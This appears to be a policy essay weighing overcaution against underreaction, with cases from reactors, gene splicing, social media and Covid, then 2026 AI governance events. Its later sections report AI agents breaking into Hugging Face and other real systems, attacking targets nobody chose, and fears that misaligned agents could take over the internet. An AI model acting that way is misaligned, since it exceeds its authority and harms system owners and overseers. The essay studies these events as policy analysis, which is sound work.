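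Defenders of caution can fairly reply that reactors may have a good safety record partly because worried regulators insisted on strong containment buildings and backup systems, so the record doesn't prove that the worry was needless. They can also reply that the number of extra deaths depends on what replaces a reactor. If Germany had closed its coal plants before its reactors, the same fear of radiation would have led to far fewer deaths. It is also unclear how much fear slowed reactor construction, because many projects ran badly over budget and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

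These replies work better for some precautions than for others. Chernobyl had no proper containment building, so requiring one was sensible. Closing a finished, well-run reactor while nearby coal plants keep operating looks like an overreaction. For people who worry about excessive caution over AI, reactors are a better example than the missile gap because they show how a precaution can kill people unnoticed, as when extra coal smoke killed Germans who can't be individually identified.

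### Gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

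The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976. It loosened them repeatedly as the dangers came to look smaller, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. By then, bacteria with a spliced human gene were producing insulin for people with diabetes.

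Admirers of Asilomar regard it as a model of how to handle an uncertain danger. The pause might have prevented a disaster if the fear had been right. Because it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, scientists lost little more than time when the fear proved wrong. Researchers used the pause to work out safeguards, and officials relaxed the rules as they learned more. The swine flu programme, which began a year later, had no similar arrangement for changing course.

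Others think the alarm was needless. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it, arguing that the dangers were imaginary and the rules a waste of effort. The scientists' warnings also frightened the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months. No known epidemic has come from the kinds of experiment that Berg and his colleagues postponed. The complaint of needless alarm is fair when applied to the stricter rules of the late 1970s, but it is weaker against the original pause, because in 1974 nobody had tested whether the altered bacteria could cause disease.

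A third group thinks that biologists acted mainly to keep control of their own field. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists who had a stake in the research continuing, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial competition and a wish to avoid outside regulation did much to loosen the rules, alongside any new evidence. The conference was not designed to prevent weapons work, and it did nothing to stop a huge secret Soviet weapons programme, already begun, that used the new techniques.

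In 2017 AI researchers followed the biologists' example and met at Asilomar, the same venue, to agree on principles for their own field. But the conditions that made the biologists' pause work would be hard to reproduce in AI. In 1974 only a few laboratories could splice genes, hardly any companies had money at stake, and the NIH could stop funding a scientist who broke its rules. Today several of the companies that would have to pause AI are competing for customers worth billions of dollars, and no single funder can restrain them. Asilomar is therefore decent evidence that experts can pause voluntarily when the pause is short and narrow and little money is at stake, but poor evidence that AI companies would accept a long one.

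### Social media

Harvard student Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook in February 2004, and twenty years later a third of the world's population used it (The Irish Times, 2024). Governments were slower to respond. The first national ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in Australia, took effect in December 2025, and France, Denmark, Malaysia and others have since moved in the same direction.

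American courts acted at about the same time. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled consumers about safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user, according to *The Case Against Social Media*, an essay in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. The user won $6 million, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by nearly every state. The full amount is about 9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, based on figures in Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

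Former social media insiders have drawn lessons for AI. Sean Evins (2025), who worked with governments on behalf of Twitter and Meta, writes in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that by the time governments tried to regulate the platforms, they were too big and too embedded in people's lives. He concludes that anyone who waits until a technology is everywhere has already lost control of it. In *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, Justin Rosenstein (2026) blames the business model. He writes that he joined to connect people, but watched the company build a product to addict them because addiction made more money.

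Evins and Rosenstein are good witnesses to how the companies behaved, but "too late" is an exaggeration. Under the August settlement, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, and will block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* points out that the algorithms that choose what most teenagers see will remain largely intact, so the remedy is partial. The delay may have left a generation of teenagers unprotected, but restrictions were still possible 22 years after Facebook's launch. People who fear losing control of AI think that regulating it late would be impossible, which makes social media a fairly mild example of the problem they have in mind.

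Social media is an example of underreaction only if it did serious harm, and researchers still disagree about whether it did. The settlement doesn't resolve the question, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the trial ended without a verdict. The Los Angeles jury's finding was about one young woman, not teenagers in general.

After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* cites the largest review yet of studies that followed young people over time (Teague and colleagues, 2026), which linked social media use to later depression, substance use and lower school achievement, among other problems. It also cites a finding that each extra hour a day goes with 13 per cent higher odds of depressive symptoms. If 10 per cent of teenagers who never used social media had such symptoms, the figure implies about 17 per cent of those who used it for five hours a day would. That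 difference is large, but it may arise because depressed teenagers spend more time online.

On the other side, University of Manchester researchers followed nearly 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found that those who began to use social media more did not later develop more symptoms of anxiety or depression, according to *Rušenje mita*, a report on the Croatian news site tportal. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a smaller Dutch study with less encouraging results. It questioned 479 teenagers every day for 100 days about their well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For almost 60 per cent of them, heavier use coincided with worse results on at least two of these measures and better results on none. Another 14 per cent had a mixture of better and worse results. TikTok and YouTube use usually coincided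 with worse results, while WhatsApp and Snapchat use more often coincided with better results or no difference.

These two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Dutch researchers compared each teenager's daily social media use with how they felt, while the British researchers looked for changes in symptoms from one school year to the next. Social media could make many bad days worse without causing much lasting illness. But neither study can establish for certain what caused what.

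Opponents of social media bans argue that governments are now overcorrecting. The clinical psychologist Monika Neff Lind (2026), in *We cannot ban our way out of a youth mental health crisis*, reviewed every experiment that asked people to give up or cut down on social media. None included anyone under 16. Among the experiments on adults, 40 per cent found no effect or a harmful one. The rest found some sign of benefit, but she describes the average benefit as small or nonexistent. She also warns that age checks invade privacy, and that software that estimates age from selfies makes more mistakes with young people and people of colour.

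Governments might have learned more, and sooner, if companies had shared what they knew. Meta surveyed teenagers about their bad experiences on its platforms, but the results became public only when a whistleblower revealed them in 2023. Governments can be blamed for not demanding such a survey, but not for ignoring results they never saw. The need to demand this kind of information may be the most useful lesson for AI, because its developers also know things about their products that outsiders don't. Requiring companies to disclose their safety data is much less burdensome than a ban, and is worth doing even if the data turn out to be reassuring.

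### Covid-19

China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Most Western governments did not order people to stay at home until the second half of March. In the United States, faulty test kits kept health officials from seeing how far the virus had spread. Britain's official inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. It reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

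A week can matter that much because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five.

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer asked readers of his essay *Something big is happening in AI* to think back to February 2020. He wrote that the world was again at the stage where a warning "seems overblown", this time about something much bigger than Covid (Shumer, 2026). He said he could now describe a piece of software to an AI model, leave for four hours and come back to find it finished, and he expected lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within a few years. By one count, the essay was read more than 70 million times.

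Most of his advice is modest. He told readers to spend an hour a day using AI, build up savings and avoid taking on debt that depends on their current income. He was worried mainly about jobs, not extinction, and he asked governments for nothing. Saving and practice demand so little that even a small chance of losing one's job would meet the threshold for action. The essay therefore supports personal preparation much better than it supports a pause in AI development, which has a far higher threshold.

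Critics objected to both the comparison and the tone. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in a reply that used Shumer's title, agreed that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed but called most of the rest irresponsible. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that a virus spreads without anyone's permission, whereas the spread of AI depends on budgets, contracts, liability rules and the habits of large organisations. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption, this objection counts more against Shumer's forecast about office work than against the fear of rogue AI agents.

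Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay from September 2026, questions Shumer's memory of February 2020. By then China had imposed lockdowns, the United States had restricted travel, and American researchers had designed one of the vaccines. Infections did not keep growing exponentially for long either. Billions of people stayed at home, and only about a third of Americans had caught the virus when mass vaccination began that December. The frightening projections of early 2020 proved wrong partly because people took them seriously. That supports early action, but it also shows the danger of assuming that a trend will continue when people have strong reasons to change it.

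Covid can also be read as a case of too much caution. Many governments closed schools in March 2020, when they knew little about how the virus affected children. Denmark began to reopen its primary schools in April, and Sweden never closed them, but many American pupils were still learning from home the following spring. Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 per cent of a normal school year's learning. Closing schools for a few weeks was a reasonable response to an unknown danger, but keeping them closed a year later is much harder to defend, because officials could by then see what had happened in places that had reopened.

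Roger Bate used to expect that people would fear AI at first and then get used to it, as they did with railways and bicycles. Covid changed his mind, he writes in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, a January 2026 essay for the Brownstone Institute, which opposed Covid lockdowns. He now worries less about technology than about the authorities who would oversee it. In his view, authorities during the pandemic treated worst-case models as fact and dissent as a moral failing, and were too embarrassed to admit mistakes. He adds that governments rarely give up emergency powers willingly. The record on that point is mixed. The American national emergency lasted until 2023, long after the crisis of the first year, but governments did lift nearly all their lockdown rules.

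If Bate is right about institutions, precautions will prevent less harm than their supporters expect and do more damage of their own. His argument doesn't show that AI is safe, so a person could accept it and still think AI dangerous enough to justify some precautions, though perhaps simpler ones that leave officials less discretion.

Comparisons with Covid multiplied after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Within a week, The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) called for a pause on AI panic rather than on AI. Nine days later, Lind described fear of AI extinction as the new Covid panic. His main argument is that AI is many different tools, used in fields as varied as medicine and defence, and that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with each of them. He is sceptical of both industry self-regulation and a single comprehensive AI law, and he warns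 that rushing produces bad regulation.

He supports this by noting that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden and was tough on big companies, had both just said that existing law applies to AI. But in the post he quotes, Khan also wrote that new efforts should accompany enforcement of existing laws. She was arguing against an excuse for inaction, so her view is not quite the one he attributes to her.

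The comparison with Covid is strongest as a warning about haste. Governments did harm by making rules in a hurry, and school closures are good evidence of this. But governments hurried partly because they had wasted February. The British inquiry concluded that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the best protection against rushed regulation is to start sooner, with measures that are easy to reverse, and both Shumer and Lind could cite Covid to support that.

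### Four sources of disagreement

Much of the argument over nuclear history comes from people using different parts of it. Without getting any facts wrong, someone can stop in 1961, after two false alarms about a rival, and conclude that fear leads to arms races, while someone who begins in 1962 sees narrow escapes followed by treaties. We can't determine from the evidence which years AI most resembles as a whole, but we can check whether a particular cause is at work again. Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap within about a year. Outsiders can also compare American and Chinese models to check claims that an American company can't slow down because a Chinese competitor is close behind.

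The main question about gene splicing is what would have happened, biologically and politically, if researchers had not postponed some experiments. Experiments have largely answered the biological question. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. Most forms of the DNA caused no infection, and the rest were far less infectious than the virus. Those results and the decades of routine gene splicing since then make it fairly safe to conclude that the postponed experiments would have done little harm.

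No experiment can show how the scientists' public caution affected legislation. Congress considered several bills to regulate gene splicing in the late 1970s and passed none of them. Perhaps legislators held back because scientists had already shown restraint, in which case Asilomar saved the field from much clumsier rules. Or perhaps the scientists' own letter created the alarm that produced the bills. What legislators wrote at the time may offer clues, but it is unlikely to settle the question. AI companies that announce dangers in their own products also can't be sure whether they are preventing harsh laws or encouraging them.

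Depression and anxiety rose among teenagers in many Western countries soon after smartphones became common in the early 2010s, but other things changed in those years too, and people often disagree about what caused the rise. *Mountains of Evidence*, from After Babel, separates the question of whether social media caused it, which social scientists still debate, from the question of whether the products are safe for children today, which is what parents and legislators need to know. Bullying and sexual blackmail on the platforms can make them unsafe whatever caused the rise in depression.

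Better evidence could settle much of the second question and perhaps some of the first. Most experiments so far ask individuals to stop using social media while their friends continue, and a teenager who leaves alone may feel left out. A ban removes everyone her age at once, so its effects could be better or worse. Australia and the countries following it are about to provide evidence on this, especially if they start on different dates and researchers measure teenagers' health before and after. Haidt and Jeff Hancock, in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, show how people who disagree can help gather evidence. Haidt thinks social media is one of two main causes of the crisis and wants under-16s kept off it, while Hancock thinks it is one of many causes and has real benefits. They are building a regular national survey together to measure how often teenagers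 come to harm on each platform, which would give them shared data even if they still disagree about bans.

Covid shows that the case for caution can depend heavily on whose losses count. School closures imposed a loss on children to protect other people, most of them much older. Act for Canada's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, an October 2026 opinion piece that connects Covid with alarm about AI, complains that nobody apologised to the pupils. Suppose that closing schools for a term would set a million children back a third of a year's learning each and prevent 500 deaths. That is about 670 lost school years for every death prevented. Researchers can and should improve both estimates, because many people who fought over closures had the figures wrong. But two people who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether the trade-off is fair, and further study of the virus would not settle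 their disagreement. Delaying AI raises a similar problem if it protects future generations but harms patients who are waiting for a cure.

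## How institutions turn warnings into action or delay

Officials can estimate a danger correctly and agree about whose losses count, yet still make the wrong decision, because they rarely suffer all the consequences of a mistake. Pressures such as a mayor's worry about votes or a company's worry about customers can make an institution overreact or underreact even when nobody in it misreads the evidence.

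### Who gets the blame

The river town does best if it evacuates whenever the chance of flooding is above 10 per cent, but the mayor has her own interests. Suppose a needless evacuation would lose her 500 votes, and a flood she hadn't prepared for would lose her only 1,000, because many people would blame the weather. If p is the chance of a flood, staying put loses her 1,000p votes on average and evacuating loses her 500(1 − p). Evacuating loses her fewer votes only when p is above one in three. If forecasters give a 20 per cent chance, she will do nothing, although she believes them and the town would be better off leaving.

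If a flood she hadn't prepared for would lose her 9,500 votes, she gains by evacuating whenever the chance of a flood is above 5 per cent. She will therefore sometimes evacuate the town when she shouldn't.

Whether blame makes officials more or less cautious depends on their job. If a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, the victims appear on the news, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know what they missed. Praise also rewards drug regulators for caution. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the American official who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. She deserved it, but it is hard to think of a regulator who became famous for approving a good drug quickly.

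### What voters reward

Voters seem to give politicians little credit for preparing for floods and hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they separately totaled federal spending on disaster relief (mostly payments to people after a disaster) and on preparedness (such as flood protection and earthquake planning). Then they checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time, so its long-standing loyalty to one party could not explain the results, and they adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

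The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose. On average, it gained nothing from preparedness.

This matters more because Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness was a very good use of money. They estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the extra spending saved about $49.4 million and cost $6.7 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. They put the total at about $15 over all later cycles, after allowing for interest and the gradual decay of things like levees. Relief spending had no clear effect on future damage.

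From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters behave this way. Relief payments arrive soon, and recipients know whom to thank. A levee may prove its worth only after the president who funded it has left office, and even then voters can't see the damage it prevented, so the preparedness paradox affects elections as well as arguments about the past. Blame also played a part. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that, after the big disasters around 1990, critics had focused on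 failures to help the victims.

The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Voters may also be less short-sighted than the election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study which found that voters were more interested in paying for preparedness than earlier work had implied, and that legislators typically assume otherwise. If so, politicians underspend partly because they misjudge the public. But people can sincerely favour preparedness when asked about it and still forget it when they vote.

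### What happens after a shock

A disaster can suddenly make people care about a danger they have ignored for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. The window usually closes before anyone can design a good new measure, so politicians tend to adopt a proposal that has already been drafted.

American drug law grew this way. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. That law gave Kelsey the power to keep thalidomide off the market. When the thalidomide story broke in 1962, Congress passed another stalled bill because it was ready. The bill sensibly required proof that drugs worked, although thalidomide's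 effectiveness had never been the problem.

People who expect a crisis therefore have good reason to draft their measures beforehand. People with bad measures also have reason to draft them early, because legislators in a hurry may not distinguish them from good ones.

### Competitors and profits

Competition can stop a precaution that everybody thinks is worthwhile. Suppose four companies are developing the same dangerous technology, and a disaster would do 50 units of damage. Each company could take a safety measure that costs it 1 unit and reduces the damage by a tenth, or 5 units. By the threshold formula, the measure is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. But if each company would suffer only a tenth of the damage, the measure would save that company at most half a unit, and the company would lose money by taking it even if disaster were certain.

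Courts can narrow the gap. If they would make the company pay for half the damage, the measure saves it up to 2.5 units and becomes worthwhile for the company at probabilities above 40 per cent. That is still twice the threshold that would be best for everyone. Liability also can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would cause far more damage than it could pay for, or that would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

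Rival countries have no such court. Each may also see the other as the main danger, as American leaders saw the Soviet Union during the missile gap, which would make going faster look like the cautious choice.

Money can distort warnings. Consultants who sold Y2K repairs profited from alarm, while asbestos manufacturers made money as long as people weren't worried about their product. The insurers who stopped covering asbestos workers by 1918 were more convincing than either group because they acted on their beliefs even though it lost them business.

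### Mythos, the break-in and the July letter

In 2026 the leading AI companies were competing fiercely, the United States had no AI safety law, and elections were due in November. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, it had unusually good evidence of danger because the model had already found security flaws. The company evidently thought that missing a real warning would be worse than acting on a false one.

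Restricting Mythos seems to have set Anthropic back, even if it was hype, as Gary Marcus and others thought. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary in the technology newsletter Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months, and so arguably missed the chance to do what ChatGPT did. Both accounts come from Amodei, but a company that only wanted publicity would have had easier ways to get it. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

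In another essay, Amodei called Mythos proof that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The White House apparently agreed about the hacking risk. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get round the safeguards against hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Officials had to use export-control law because they had nothing more suitable. That month Trump also signed an order letting companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Both the ban and the order may have been politically easy, though they look inconsistent. A hack that used an American model would have been an obvious failure on the president's watch, and a short ban risked little.

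In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that the signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, and were not yet asking anyone to do so. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan made a similar case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They favour "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. In Kingdon's terms, both groups were trying to have a proposal ready before a policy window opened.

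OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the opportunity for political action took a while to develop. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that the break-in was not yet a big story in mid-August. The public was much angrier about data centres. Then new reports made the incident look worse, and people who feared misaligned AI found allies among people who already disliked the industry. The incident had hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, so its political effect depended heavily on what people thought it foreshadowed.

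Anthropic responded by temporarily changing its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, two months before he would have received his shares in the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He could hardly have been trying to raise the share price for his own benefit. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The disclosure was better evidence of danger than the resignation, but Coxon attracted far more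 attention.

His colleagues Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams both work on AI safety at leading companies, but their inside knowledge had not brought them close to agreement on the risk of human extinction. Assuming no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, Hubinger put it at more than 10 per cent, while Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent.

Coxon also described the effect of rivalry in an interview reported in Polish broadcaster RMF's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He said people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. Staff at every other company can reason the same way. He hoped alarming incidents would lead to regulation but was pessimistic about restraining the contest between the United States and China.

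On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents attacking targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, and he thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was extrapolating from a small number of incidents, though he had unusually good access to the newest models.

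He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not support the six-month pause that researchers called for in 2023. He says it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks an extra year or two now, with much better models to study, could greatly reduce the risk.

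This is a good reason to think that laboratory research would have achieved little during a pause in 2023, but a weaker reason to think the time would have been useless. In July 2026 the employees complained that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI. It takes years to train evaluators and negotiate methods of inspection, and people could have started before models were dangerous, even without a pause. Amodei did call for regulation when he testified to the Senate in July 2023. The most serious omission of 2023 may therefore have been the lack of preparation, whatever one thinks of the pause.

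### How rivals and governments replied

Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he wanted to avoid both losing control of AI and letting one company, person or country accumulate too much power. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also supportive, but none of these responses committed the companies to a particular speed.

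Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, plainly more worried about losing to China than about AI escaping human control. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that some guardrails were possible. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and said the idea that AI would take over the world was a hoax.

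There was evidence for part of this fear, since Chinese companies had been narrowing the gap with the best American models. But Trump also said that the United States was ahead, which would give it some room to slow down. How dangerous it is to come second depends on how much a short lead matters. If AI systems will soon improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but so could a mistake in controlling them. If AI is a more ordinary technology, loss of control is less likely, and a country that came second could catch up later. It is therefore hard to argue that a small lead would be decisive while dismissing the danger of losing control of AI.

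Trump's allies attacked Amodei's motives. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI until March, called the proposal "regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, said that slowing down would suit companies with competitors close behind, and that talk of danger was useful hype before a sale of shares. Trump asked instead when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

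Sacks and Trump can't both be right, because rules that bankrupted the leading AI companies would not protect them. Sacks's complaint that the rules would protect those companies is more plausible, since a rich company can pay for audits and delays that would cripple a small one. Exempting companies far from the frontier would answer part of his complaint, but a newcomer that caught up would still face the full burden with much less money.

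He also suggested that Anthropic was worried about lawsuits, because a damaging cyberattack by one of its products could make it liable for enormous sums. That is a poor objection to the warning, since liability is meant to make companies worry about the harm their products do, and a company afraid of being sued presumably thinks there is a real chance of harm. Those who offered reassurance had interests too. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, sells the chips companies need to train larger models.

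The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China and preserving American dominance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Three days later, the same newspaper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts thought both American camps in the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and disagreed only about how.

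The accusation had some basis. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China would have been agreeing to slow down while it was behind and short of chips. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds, so the nuclear precedent fits rather well in this respect.

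Export controls were only part of the explanation, because the Chinese government also had its own reasons to press ahead. It updated its AI safety framework on 14 September to reduce threats to its political system and infrastructure, but did not intend the new safeguards to hold back Chinese developers. *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, published by the Argentine outlet Mejor Informado, reports that Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and a global pact on governing it at a summit in New Delhi. Open-source models make it harder to control the pace of AI development, because nobody can recall the files once thousands of people have copied them.

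*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compared the fearful industry and the fearless governments to Robert Oppenheimer and Harry Truman. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb but had little say in what presidents did with it. Unlike Oppenheimer, Amodei ran a company and could slow down part of the industry himself.

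### The accord and the hotline

Congress could do little with the opportunity to act that arose in September. The House of Representatives went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the elections. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies were responsible for making their own products safe, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, blamed the Republicans for inaction.

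The White House moved faster. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. They agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems
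- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the whole process and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This was a notable change for Trump, who had just called the companies' fears a hoax. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor or an easy test, and outsiders would find it hard to compare companies.

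The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan and leaves out the other two. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy window, because outside evaluators already existed and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit them, while nobody had a working method for limiting the pace of a whole industry. Audits also fit Trump's view of the danger, since they didn't require the United States to slow down. At the signing, he said the contest would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

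The talks with China ended in a similar compromise. At Trump and Xi's summit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline might stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and it doesn't require either country to slow its AI development. American and Soviet leaders agreed on a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but continued their arms race.

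### Anthropic's November measures

By November there was better evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But it found staff accounts very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from the published report.

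Many people shortened their forecasts in response. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz generally wants more caution than the companies do, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also wondered why they had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

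On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He also announced voluntary measures by Anthropic. The main one, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files needed to run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

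As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for how much the delay would postpone dangerous AI, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start its training run in January with better methods than it had in November. The two judgments are compatible, because six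 weeks can be a long time to keep customers waiting for a model and still make little difference to the pace of research.

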